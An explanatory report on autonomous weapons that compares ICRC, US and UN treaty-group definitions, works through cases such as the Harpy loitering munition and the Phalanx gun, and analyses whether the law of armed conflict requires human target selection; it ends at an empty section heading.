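# Autonomous weapons: is handing the use of force to machines the main source of legal and ethical risk?

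## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does it decide?

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mainly guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Better sensors, cheap drones and machine learning now let militaries consider sending weapons out to look for vehicles, or possibly people, in places where civilians may be present.

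Governments, lawyers and campaign groups have argued for more than a decade over whether to ban autonomous weapons or limit them. Many think the central problem is handing over the use of force, so that in a given attack a machine rather than a person selects and strikes the target. Others worry more about weapons that work badly, attacks on people rather than equipment, officers who approve strikes without thinking, or arms races. The machine takes over a smaller part of the attack than the word "autonomous" suggests, and judging between these views requires knowing which part.

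### The definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, gives the fuller of the two definitions in common use. Its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC adds that after a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed, sound or radio signals, and the weapon strikes when the readings fit a "target profile". This profile is the set of readings the weapon treats as a target, such as the radar signature and speed of a type of military vehicle.

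The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", as DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The department shortened the 2012 version's "human operator" to "operator" in 2023 but, as Human Rights Watch noted in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), it defines an operator as a person, so the meaning stayed the same. The definition includes weapons that a person watches and can stop.

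The Directive does not forbid any of this. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the policy does not require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each strike, although officials often cite such a rule. The White House has since told the Pentagon to review and update the Directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), so the 2023 wording may change.

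Both definitions are based on two functions, selecting and attacking targets. The ICRC named these the "critical functions" to distinguish them from other automated functions in a modern weapon, such as navigation, flight control and self-diagnosis. Some texts list identification as a further function, and diplomats have debated for years whether "select" already covers "identify".

Those diplomats meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons which injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover particular kinds of weapon, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2013 the member states put autonomous weapons on the agenda, and in 2016 they set up an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on the subject. The GGE's draft text of June 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination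 of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) traces the text through its successive versions.

The US policy also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what a person selected.

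### Remote control, AI and automation

Remote control is different from autonomy. An armed drone is not an autonomous weapon if its pilot finds the target and fires, even from another continent. Distance isn't the test, since a gun on a crewed warship can be autonomous. A weapon that keeps operating after losing its radio link is not necessarily autonomous either. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small American attack drone that flies into its target, could keep chasing a target after the connection dropped, but an operator had already chosen that target. Under the ICRC's definition, autonomy in locking on to a target that someone has defined beforehand does not make a weapon autonomous.

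An autonomous weapon may use artificial intelligence but need not. The ICRC's definition covers even a simple sensor wired to a fuse. Conversely, much military AI applies no force. Decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for people, fall outside the definition because a person makes at least one decision between their output and any use of force.

Automation is harder to distinguish from autonomy, because there is no agreed line between them. People often call a system automated if it follows fixed rules and autonomous if it has more latitude. The United Kingdom took roughly that view in 2018, when it told the GGE that the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, can detect a target from parameters its controller has specified but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning. The ICRC and US definitions do not require such reasoning. Under them, a weapon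 that follows a fixed rule is autonomous if it uses that rule to select what it hits, with no person involved. This test is easier to apply because it does not require judging how clever the machine is.

The same weapon can count as autonomous in one attack but not in another. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can run a whole mission by themselves, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. So it makes more sense to ask whether a machine performed the critical functions in a particular attack than whether the drone itself is autonomous.

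### One attack, step by step

Israel Aerospace Industries makes the Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s designed to destroy air-defence radars. It circles over an area until it finds a target, then crashes into it.

People do most of the work on an attack of this kind before launch. Leaders and commanders settle which kinds of target their forces may attack. In NATO, for instance, the alliance's political body, the North Atlantic Council, approves the target sets, and the commander gives guidance on what belongs on the no-strike list. If they permit attacks on enemy air-defence radars, specialists compile a library of the signals those radars give off, which serves as the target profile. A planner chooses the area where the munition will circle, which also determines what other transmitters will be within reach, whether or not the planner realises it. The crew then load the instructions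 and launch. The launch activates the munition, which can then strike without further human action.

From there the munition operates alone. It flies to the area, circles, searches for radar emissions and compares any it detects with the library. If a signal matches, the munition dives on the radar without a person confirming the choice. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the munition breaks off the attack.

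The crew can launch a Harpy without knowing where any radar is. The American HARM missile also homes in on radar signals, but in standard use a crew fires it at one radar that someone has already found, and the missile's seeker only improves the aim. The two weapons do much the same thing in the last seconds. They differ in whether a person had that radar in mind beforehand, and the difference is one of degree. Sari notes that if the user allows a missile like the HARM to attack any radar of a given class within a search area, it begins to fall into the same category as the Harpy.

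So the Harpy determines whether a strike happens and, if so, which radar is hit, where and when. People determine beforehand that radars are fair targets and which signals identify one. The ICRC objects to calling what the weapon does a "decision", arguing that a human always decides to launch it and carry out the attack. Sari notes that military doctrine treats target selection as a process of many stages that narrows a pool of candidates. With a weapon like the Harpy, people do the early narrowing and the machine does the last of it. On Sari's account, the machine does select targets, but from a set that people have defined.

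A weapon could in principle carry out the whole targeting process, from discovering a new kind of target to checking that the target is lawful. Sari thinks this is unrealistic for any weapon currently in the field. Such a weapon would need on-board computing close to that of an intelligence centre, live access to wider intelligence, and the ability to judge how reliable a source is.

### Three legal duties

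International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, imposes the same duties on whoever launches a Harpy as on the user of any other weapon.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. They must also spare combatants who are surrendering, or who are wounded or sick and out of the fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

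A Harpy's crew must consider all of this before they know which radar the weapon will hit. How far the law lets them do so in advance is disputed.

### Five cases

What a user knows at activation varies a great deal from one weapon to the next. Five cases cover most of the range.

The most familiar autonomous weapon is a ship's defensive gun in automatic mode. The Phalanx entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. It searches for threats, detects, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks for a kill without operator input during the engagement. The officer who switches it on knows where the ship is and what sort of object will trigger the gun, and can find out what traffic is nearby, but does not know which missile will come or whether any will. An operator usually watches guns of this kind and can cancel an engagement. The US Department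 of Defense's 2012 policy allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers, but did not allow them to select humans as targets.

The crew launching a Harpy-type munition know the search area, roughly how long the search will last, and which signals are in its library of radar signals. They may not know whether there is any radar in the area. If there is one, they don't know its exact position or who will be beside it when the munition dives.

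The drone that searches for armed people is the least documented of the five. The ICRC says militaries currently use autonomous weapons against objects, not people. The best-known possible exception is from Libya, where Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones reportedly attacked retreating forces in March 2020. A United Nations panel of experts said the drones had a "fire, forget and find" capability, and some analysts concluded that they had been fully autonomous; the manufacturer, STM, disputes this. The user of such a drone would know the search area, the flight time and the target profile, which might be a human figure carrying something shaped like a rifle. But the user would not know which people would fit that profile, how many there would be, or whether they would be fighting or trying to surrender when the drone found them.

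In other cases, software proposes targets and a person quickly approves them. Israel's Habsora system reportedly works this way, cross-referencing telephone, imagery and location data to confirm, for instance, that a suspect telephone is at a certain address, and then alerting a human analyst. The important decision here is the approval, since there may be no autonomous weapon to activate. The approver knows the particular target and its location, which is more than a Harpy's crew know. But much of that knowledge comes from the software, and someone who spends only seconds on each proposal may not know why the software made it. Neither the ICRC nor the Pentagon would call the software an autonomous weapon, but that boundary could move. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes revised US targeting doctrine that anticipates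 systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them.

The anti-personnel landmine is the crudest of the five devices, and people disagree about whether it belongs with the others. A person's presence, proximity or contact sets it off. The soldier who lays it knows where it is and what will trigger it, but not who will come along or when. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a sensor triggers the force without human intervention. Sari excludes them because a mine typically applies no criteria to tell one person from another and does not choose among possible targets, so in his view it does not select a target. The GGE has also left mines to the CCW protocol that already covers them, and in 1997 most states banned anti-personnel mines outright.

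## Why do many see the handover of force as the central problem?

Phalanx guns have picked out and fired at targets on their own since 1980, and for three decades they provoked little argument. The later argument was about a broader issue than any one gun. At a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, the ICRC said it had urged states for years to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

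The strong version of this view, which this report calls the handover claim, holds that the legal and ethical risks of autonomous weapons arise mainly because a machine, not a person, selects and attacks the target. This goes further than the ICRC's sentence, because someone can want people to keep such decisions without believing that most of the danger comes from giving them up.

### Where the claim comes from

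The ICRC raised the subject in 2011, when it asked states to think through the legal, ethical and social issues before building such weapons. Two years later Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on "lethal autonomous robots" because they might threaten the rights to life and dignity. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017) describes ethics and human rights as the first concern to attract international attention. (UNIDIR is the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, an autonomous research body in Geneva.)

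In March 2014 the ICRC brought together officials from 21 states and 13 independent experts, and its report on the meeting records several worries. One was that software could not make the judgements the law of war requires, and probably would not be able to for a long time. Another was that a court might struggle to convict anyone if a weapon behaved unpredictably. The last was whether it is acceptable to the public conscience for a machine to take life-and-death decisions, even if it could obey the law. Better software might deal with the first worry and clearer rules on liability with the second, but engineering cannot resolve the last. The ICRC did not rank them, and it warned that the points in its summary did not necessarily reflect a convergence of views.

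At its next expert meeting, in 2016, the ICRC linked these worries to two functions, selecting targets and attacking them. It argued that every weapon with autonomy in these functions raises the same core questions, set out in its report on the meeting: whether the weapon can perform them lawfully in the circumstances where its users intend to use it, whether anyone can be held accountable if something goes wrong, and whether it is ethically acceptable for the weapon to perform them independently.

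In 2018 the ICRC submitted a report, *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems*, to the GGE. Sari cites it as an example of the widespread working assumption that these weapons do not define their own sets of targets. So the ICRC's definition already covered machines that select targets from a class people have chosen, and its argument was not only about future machines that choose their own enemies.

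*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls "loss of control over the use of force" the central concern. Boulanin and colleagues explain that something in the surroundings triggers the weapon, so the person who activates it does not know which target it will hit, or when, or where. They argue that this endangers civilians, makes the law difficult to apply and raises ethical doubts. It also creates a military problem, since commanders want to know what their weapons will do.

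This argument is better than the bare statement that machines should not decide, because it gives a mechanism that one can check. It is also more modest than it sounds. According to the study, autonomy will never remove people entirely from decisions about force, but it puts more distance in time, space and understanding between a person's decision and the result. Because that distance can be short or long, the handover looks more like a matter of degree than a line that a weapon either crosses or doesn't.

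### Who may use force?

Some of the worry has little to do with the law of war. *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), the paper that resulted from UNIDIR's own expert meeting in March 2014, suggested that the issue of greatest concern might be the proper role of people in the decision to use force, rather than the technology. UNIDIR wanted governments to ask whether they would want a weapon to do something if it were able to.

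Whom, or what, a society authorises to use force in its name is a political question. A weapons test can't answer it, and neither can a legal review that only checks compliance with existing rules. Most states reserve that authority for soldiers and police officers who act under orders. UNIDIR pointed out that many armed forces have been moving decisions about attacks further up the chain of command, because modern communications allow it and because a badly judged strike can do unacceptable political damage. A weapon that decides for itself when to attack goes against this trend. UNIDIR also thought that autonomous weapons, if they became common, would probably spread to policing and peacekeeping, where ministries other than defence would have to decide whether to accept them.

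This concern would remain even if a weapon were perfectly accurate. But a society that considered the question could still decide to allow some weapons and refuse others. The Phalanx has drawn little controversy, which suggests that many people would accept a gun that shoots only at missiles.

UNIDIR also gave a reason to be wary of the claim that the handover is the central problem. It thought the debate on autonomy was a proxy for other concerns, including discomfort about how states had used armed drones in Pakistan and Yemen. People flew those drones by remote control and fired their missiles. To the extent that autonomous weapons disturb people for the same reasons, such as the attacker's remoteness or the unfairness of a fight in which only one side is at risk, their objection is not to the handover.

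### Why look at the critical functions?

The ICRC introduced the term "critical functions" to single out the automated tasks that raise legal or ethical concern. UNIDIR argued similarly in 2014 that autonomy is a characteristic of particular functions, not a kind of object, so when someone calls a system autonomous, one should ask which function they mean. People generally accept automatic navigation. Some are less comfortable with automatic target selection, and some worry a great deal about a machine that decides to use force and releases the weapon. Sari quotes Switzerland's August 2018 statement to the GGE that autonomy as such was not the issue: "What matters is the nature of the tasks that are performed autonomously."

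Focusing on functions also keeps the definition from going out of date, because the ICRC's core questions apply to both a simple radar-guided gun and a drone that learns. UNIDIR warned that if diplomats tied a definition to technical features too early, manufacturers or armed forces could easily get round it.

The test covers weapons already in service, so governments have existing systems to study. By the ICRC's count in 2016, at least 30 states had guns or missiles that defend against incoming fire in this way. One speaker at the 2016 meeting described the C-RAM, a land version of the Phalanx that protects bases from rockets and mortar rounds. Operators constantly feed its computer the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, which it uses to work out zones where the gun may fire. The rounds destroy themselves if they miss. A commander decides when to switch the system on, watches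 it and can switch it off. The speaker knew of no reported case of collateral damage in eleven years, which is encouraging, although some harm may have gone unreported. Another speaker said that Iron Dome, the Israeli missile-defence system, had intercepted almost 90 per cent of its targets but had sometimes mistaken friendly aircraft for threats.

These weapons select and attack targets on their own, but their users limit the danger by restricting what the weapons can shoot at, where and for how long. The ICRC hoped governments would use such restrictions as a guide when setting limits on newer weapons.

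Some participants at the 2016 meeting thought the ICRC's definition was too broad for regulation because it covered weapons that states consider lawful. The ICRC answered that it was using the definition to study the subject, not to prepare a prohibition. That was a fair answer at a seminar, but it became less useful once diplomats started drafting rules in nearly the same words.

One speaker agreed that selecting and attacking were critical, but argued that what people do elsewhere in the targeting process also affects whether a weapon is legally acceptable. The same discussion included the example of a ground robot with strict limits on what it may attack and complete freedom in how it gets there. It could drive through a village and hurt civilians on the way. The example shows that an autonomous weapon can kill people through a function that nobody calls critical, but it doesn't defeat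 the focus on critical functions, because the robot's driving raises no question about who decided to attack the villagers.

### Three versions of the claim

People who call the handover the central problem may mean that it causes the risks, that it is what the risks have in common, or that it is the best place to set rules. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

The boldest version of this view is that the handover causes harm. Boulanin and colleagues describe a mechanism, in which a user who does not know what the weapon will hit cannot check who is standing beside the target. This seems right, but how much the user doesn't know depends on how they use the weapon. A crew that sends a munition over empty sea for ten minutes to look for one type of warship knows far more about what the munition will hit than a crew that sends one over a town for a day. If the handover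 does cause harm, it does so in combination with the surroundings, the target profile and the length of the search.

On the common-thread version, the risks may have separate causes, but they all arise when a machine selects and attacks targets. The ICRC's core questions from 2016 fit this reading well. UNIDIR's 2017 primer fits it less well, because it lists legal and ethical concerns alongside proliferation, arms races, unstable relations between rival states, accidents, and civilian technology that armed groups could adapt. Some risks also arise when a human keeps control, since an enemy can hack a remotely controlled drone and an armed group can copy one. UNIDIR concluded that the definition and policy people favour depend on what worries them. If so, the handover may look like the common thread partly because the people looking for one began with concerns about law and ethics.

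The rule-making version does not depend on either of these claims being true. Bars check customers' ages because age is easy to check, even though people do not suddenly become sensible drinkers on a particular birthday. Rules about the handover might likewise be a good way to prevent harm that has several causes. Boulanin and colleagues defend human control partly on such practical grounds, because it means states do not need a technical definition and it should still apply when the technology has changed.

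Checking is difficult because, as UNIDIR observed in 2014, users may be able to turn autonomy on or off. An inspector who examines a drone on the ground may therefore not learn how it will be used. Most of the measures that Boulanin and colleagues recommend also leave the handover in place. They recommend limits on the weapon's targets, area and running time; control of the surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out; and ways for a person to supervise and intervene where necessary. Only supervision puts a person back into the attack once the weapon is running. The other measures make the machine less likely to hit the wrong thing, but still leave it to select and attack targets. This is consistent with the rule-making version of the argument, but harder to reconcile with the view that the handover itself is the cause.

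### Two tests

One way to test the causal version of the claim is to compare an autonomous weapon with the same weapon, used in the same area against the same enemy, when a person chooses each target and fires. If just as many civilians die either way, the handover did not cause the deaths.

The person must make a real choice, however. UNIDIR borrowed a thought experiment from Article 36, a British campaign group, in which an operator presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. This operator takes part in every strike, but the risk is almost the same as if the machine fired by itself. The handover is fully removed only if the operator has enough time and information to refuse.

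The other test keeps the handover but changes something else, to see whether the risk changes too. UNIDIR's 2014 paper suggests a way to do this by comparing highly autonomous systems that work against sea mines in remote, slowly changing waters with ones that work in a city full of civilians. It predicts that people will judge the two very differently. A machine may be selecting and attacking targets in both places, so if the danger is much greater in the city, the surroundings must account for much of it.

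Neither test fully isolates the effect of the handover. Having a person choose the targets also slows the weapon and limits how many strikes one operator can handle in an hour, so any fall in civilian deaths might come from the slower pace rather than better choices. The tests cannot help assess the argument that killing by machine violates human dignity, because under that argument the handover is wrong in itself, whatever the casualty figures. They are also of little use for the rule-making version, which depends on whether states would obey the rules and whether anyone could tell if they did.

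### Two troublesome verbs

Both tests assume that people can tell when a handover has happened. Diplomats have spent years on this question, and much of the difficulty is in defining the verbs "identify" and "select".

The ICRC's March 2014 formula listed four functions: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. In April 2015 it reduced these to two by widening "select" to include searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, but four days later its closing statement to the same meeting again listed "identifying" separately. The 2014 report had also been inconsistent, using the shorter "selecting and attacking" in places. In 2018 the United Kingdom separated detection from selection. It thought a machine could handle detection without raising much of a moral problem, but was less sure about selection.

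The GGE's own wording then went back and forth, as Sari traces in detail.

| Date | Functions in the GGE's text |
|---|---|
| 2019 | identification, selection or engagement |
| August 2024 | identify, select and engage, or support these tasks |
| November 2024 | identify and/or select, and engage |
| May 2025 | select and engage |
| December 2025 | identify, select and engage |
| June 2026 | identify, select and engage, with an exception for targets that people have determined |

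Sentry Tech, an Israeli gun post for guarding borders, shows why it matters whether a definition of autonomous weapons joins selecting and attacking targets with "and" or "or". As the ICRC described it in 2016, the system can select human targets, but an operator attacks them by remote control. The gun therefore has one of the essential characteristics of an autonomous weapon if the definition uses "or", as in 2019, but does not qualify if it uses "and".

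States that wanted "and" feared that new rules would cover weapons they already use lawfully. Those that preferred "and/or" feared a loophole, because a government could exempt a weapon by giving a person just one of the listed tasks, even nominally. At a session in 2025, supporters of "and" cited the 2019 text as their authority, although that text says "or".

The chair tried to end the argument in May 2025 by dropping "identify", reasoning that nobody can select a target without identifying it. Many delegations accepted this, but others insisted that identifying and selecting were distinct phases of targeting. The ICRC then proposed restoring "identify", reversing its 2015 position, and defined it as the system scanning its surroundings and matching a person or object against a target profile. The December 2025 draft restored the verb without the definition.

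That omission can cause confusion, since Sari counts five meanings of "identify" in the GGE's discussions: noticing that an object is there, matching it to a profile, confirming that it is the specific target the user intended, building the profile before launch, and judging that the target is lawful. Software can match an object to a profile even if no one has shown that it can make the legal judgement, so delegates who agree that a machine may "identify" targets could be agreeing to quite different things.

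The December draft also made clear that a weapon can be autonomous even if people have set its target profile. Some delegations objected that this might cover ordinary homing missiles. The chair's text gained an exception in March 2026, and by June it excluded any system whose users determine "the specific target or group of targets". The definition therefore excludes a missile fired at a radar that someone has already located, but includes a Harpy sent to look for radars. The word "group" will be hard to apply in cases like the scattered tank formation, where the users chose a group that no longer exists as a group. The GGE's final report of September 2026 also describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

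### Is there ever a clean handover?

Sari thinks the search for the right list of verbs is mistaken because it assumes that identifying and selecting are whole tasks, which one can give either to a person or to a machine. In military practice, people and machines gather information at several points, and someone makes a choice at several points too. In NATO's planned targeting, somebody first proposes a target for a list of candidates. Staff check the intelligence behind it and whether an attack would be lawful. The target may then go on a list of valid targets, a list of restricted ones or a list of things not to strike. The commander later approves a list in order of priority, and the unit that carries out the attack must still confirm that it has found the right target.

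Because an autonomous weapon takes over only the end of this process, Sari concludes that people and machine always share selection. He argues that the GGE should return to "select and engage", interpret "select" broadly, and focus on which parts of selection people do before activation and which they leave to the machine.

He believes this would also address the worry about nominal human approval, but that is less clear. An operator who approves every strike without scrutiny has still intervened after activation, and under most definitions that alone means the weapon is not autonomous. Asking who does what would show how little the operator contributes, but the definition would still need a standard for when a contribution is too small to count.

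Even if selection is always shared, people still hand part of it to the machine. They choose a class of targets, and the machine settles which target in that class to hit, when and where. Sari himself holds that the machine picks out the particular target, and he thinks this matters in law because the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object under attack. The argument of Boulanin and colleagues depends only on this smaller handover, since the user they describe does not know the exact target, time or place when activating the weapon.

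The smaller handover varies widely in size. A crew leaves the machine very little to decide when it sends a munition over a patch of desert for ten minutes to look for one type of radar. It leaves much more when it sends a drone over a city for a day to look for anyone carrying a rifle. The June 2026 draft puts both weapons in the same category.

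## Does the law of war require a person to decide?

No treaty on the law of war explicitly requires a person to choose each target. The main rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and does not mention autonomous weapons. People who think the law already requires a human decision have to infer this from rules that diplomats wrote with human attackers in mind. If that inference is correct, handing the choice to a machine is itself a legal problem. Otherwise, doing so is a legal problem only when it leads someone to break a rule that would apply to any weapon.

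### The argument from the rules

The ICRC argues that states and armed groups are abstractions, so they can comply with the law only through what people decide and do. Article 57 of the Protocol, on precautions, places several duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC infers that commanders and soldiers must themselves determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine.

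An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always qualifies. A civilian vehicle that an army has borrowed to carry troops to the front qualifies only while the army is using it that way. People are harder to classify. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack him while he is stealing them if he is doing it to help the enemy, because he is then taking part in the fighting, but not if he only wants to profit from the theft. The sensor data could be identical in both cases.

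The person who activates an autonomous weapon cannot ask these questions about the actual target, because they don't know what it will be. The ICRC concludes that users must instead assess every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area of operation and at any time while it is active, and allow for any change they could reasonably foresee. It thinks users can do this only under strict limits on targets, area, duration and the presence of civilians.

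So the argument supports conditions on using autonomous weapons but does not show that all of them are illegal. Its point about the user's ignorance is more convincing than its point about who has to obey the law. A taxpayer has a legal duty to file a correct return and is liable for mistakes, but may use software to work out the figures. Likewise, commanders' legal duty does not settle how much of the work they must do themselves. To show that targeting is different, the argument would have to explain why a human being must make these particular judgements.

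### A duty to use discretion

In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) find a reason to require a person to decide in administrative law, which governs how officials use public power. In many countries, a court can overturn an official's decision if the official applied a fixed policy without considering whether the case called for an exception. They treat modern warfare as states using executive power against individuals, and argue that the same obligation to exercise discretion should apply. The comparison is more natural now than when most wars were fought between national armies. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2014) observed in *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems* that most wars now involve a state and a non-state group, and that the violence has no clear limits in space or time.

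On this view, autonomous weapons are unlawful because a machine cannot exercise discretion, and better aim would not make them lawful. Sari lists Lieblich and Benvenisti among the few writers who accept the implication that armed forces could never lawfully use an autonomous weapon.

This argument seems to be more a proposal about what the law should be than a reading of what it is. Armies rely on orders, which are largely meant to stop the soldiers who receive them from weighing the matter again. Soldiers are legally expected to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, but a gunner who fires at a set of coordinates may exercise hardly any discretion about who is there. If the officer who gave the order exercised that discretion on the gunner's behalf, then an officer who sends out a Harpy also exercises discretion, at least about the kind of target and the area. The argument is also weaker for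 weapons like the Phalanx, because shooting at missiles is not using state power against an individual in any ordinary sense.

*Programmed to Obey* (2025), an article in a human rights law journal, makes a related argument. The law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to, so a soldier with an enemy in his sights may let him go. The article holds that this capacity to do more than the law demands is central to how war is regulated, and it opposes autonomous weapons even if they would follow the rules better than people do. That may be a good reason to restrict them, but it does not show that existing law already does so, because a weapon that never spares a legitimate target breaks no rule if sparing them is optional.

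### An analysis without an analyst

By contrast, Jensen (2020) argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to carry it out. He goes through the article clause by clause, from verifying the target to cancelling an attack that has become unlawful, and finds nothing that would exclude a machine in principle. In his view, the standard should be the best possible application of the law, whether or not a human could achieve it.

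The US Department of Defense has taken a similar position. Jensen quotes a 2019 speech by Paul Ney, then the department's General Counsel, who said that existing treaties do not try to increase human control as such. Ney accepted that human control can help armed forces follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, but did not think it should be an end in itself.

Jensen supports his reading with a scenario from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. A fighter pilot has orders to bomb an enemy position but cannot see it because of bad weather. A targeting team that includes a lawyer has already reviewed the target. The pilot relies on the team's briefing, on an onboard computer that suggests when to release the bomb, and on the bomb's guidance system. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law. Jensen points out that armed forces carry out attacks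 like this all the time.

The scenario shows that armed forces already spread legal judgement across an organisation and rely heavily on machines, but it does not show that a machine can take over the final choice of target. People had examined the position the pilot was going to bomb before the aircraft took off, whereas nobody has examined the particular radar that a Harpy will hit.

There is less disagreement about the weapons that exist today. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly because it believed they could not meet legal standards. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, replied that if this were true, the weapons would already be unlawful under customary law. The United Kingdom made much the same point to the GGE in 2019. Both Schmitt and the United Kingdom therefore accept that armed forces may not use a machine that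 can't comply with the law.

Jensen accepts that machines cannot yet exercise human-like judgement, and Sari reports almost universal agreement that AI cannot yet make the judgements proportionality requires. So even on Jensen's reading, people must for now make those judgements themselves or use the weapon only where none will be needed.

It may also be hard to tell whether a machine has done the right analysis. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who notes that terms like "proportionality" look imprecise to a programmer. The vagueness may be deliberate, since it leaves room for context and lets people challenge a commander's decision afterwards. But a learning system needs precisely labelled examples, and Venkatasubramanian doubts that anyone can produce them for deliberately vague terms.

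### What does verifying a target involve?

How much of the legal work a machine could do depends on what that work involves. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of the Protocol requires attackers to verify, as far as is feasible, that a target is military and that no other rule in the Protocol protects it. This duty is also part of customary law, so it binds states that have not joined the Protocol. Sari divides the duty into four elements.

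- **Gathering information.** The attacker collects evidence about the possible target and its surroundings.
- **Judging reliability.** The attacker considers how far to trust the evidence, which may be old, mistaken or planted by the enemy.
- **Legal characterisation.** The attacker decides whether the target meets the definition of a military objective and whether any rule forbids attacking it.
- **Picking out the individual target.** The attacker confirms that the person or object about to be hit is the one to which the other three steps relate. Sari calls this "individuation".

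Much of Sari's argument depends on individuation. He points out that an attacker can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object in front of a sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. The Article refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and the ICRC's draft rules of 1958 already required attackers to make sure that these were "duly identified".

Courts have also insisted on evidence about the particular target. In *Strugar*, a case about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did not accept a bare claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls, and it found no credible intelligence about the specific target. In *Dragomir Milošević*, a case about the siege of Sarajevo, the tribunal's appeals judges held that the character of a zone does not settle whether attacks there are lawful, and that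 attackers must distinguish military from civilian targets case by case.

The duty does not demand certainty. Negotiators thought it unrealistic to require attackers to ensure that every target was military, so they rejected a draft that said this and chose "everything feasible" instead. States differ on how sure an attacker must be. Norway's military manual permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. Sari doubts that there is one fixed threshold and thinks the required confidence depends on the military advantage at stake and the danger of getting it wrong.

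Checking a target once may not be enough. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit using it has moved elsewhere. An attacker who approved the building as a target last week therefore has to keep the information about it up to date until the strike.

### The Harpy's share of the work

Sari applies the four elements to a munition modelled on the Harpy. The crew and the machine divide the work as follows.

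| Element | What people do before launch | What the munition does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collect intelligence on enemy radars and their signals | Detects radar signals in the search area |
| Judging reliability | Set how closely a signal must match the library | Checks each signal against that standard |
| Legal characterisation | Decide that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives | Applies the category it has been given |
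| Picking out the individual target | Cannot do this yet | Settles on one particular radar |

Legal characterisation is the only element that people can complete before launch. They cannot identify the individual target because they do not yet have a particular radar to examine. Sari concludes that the duty of verification continues after launch, until the munition has identified the radar it will hit.

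The munition's share of the work is still modest. It recognises a radar by its hostile signal, which also places the radar in the category that people have approved. It then strikes at once, so it doesn't have to track the target for long.

Sari contrasts this with a more demanding case based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can learn what a type of target looks like. In standard use, the pilot assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a version that searches an area for both air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery, ranks what it finds and chooses among them. Such a weapon would use visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, and a civilian vehicle might share some of those features. If the weapon also adjusted its own target profile as it learned, it would begin to change the legal category, supposedly the only part of the task that people had already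 completed.

Proportionality is harder still, because even if the Harpy identifies the target radar perfectly, the expected civilian harm depends on who and what is nearby. Sari argues that nobody can complete the proportionality assessment until there is a specific target, so the crew can't complete it at launch. He sees three ways to deal with the problem.

The weapon could send information to a person to make the assessment, but this would slow the attack. It could make the assessment itself, which is beyond current technology. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detected possible civilian harm, which would avoid the need for the assessment but severely limit the weapon's usefulness. A weapon that senses only radar signals could do none of these on its own, because it would have no information about the people near the radar.

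### When does the attack begin?

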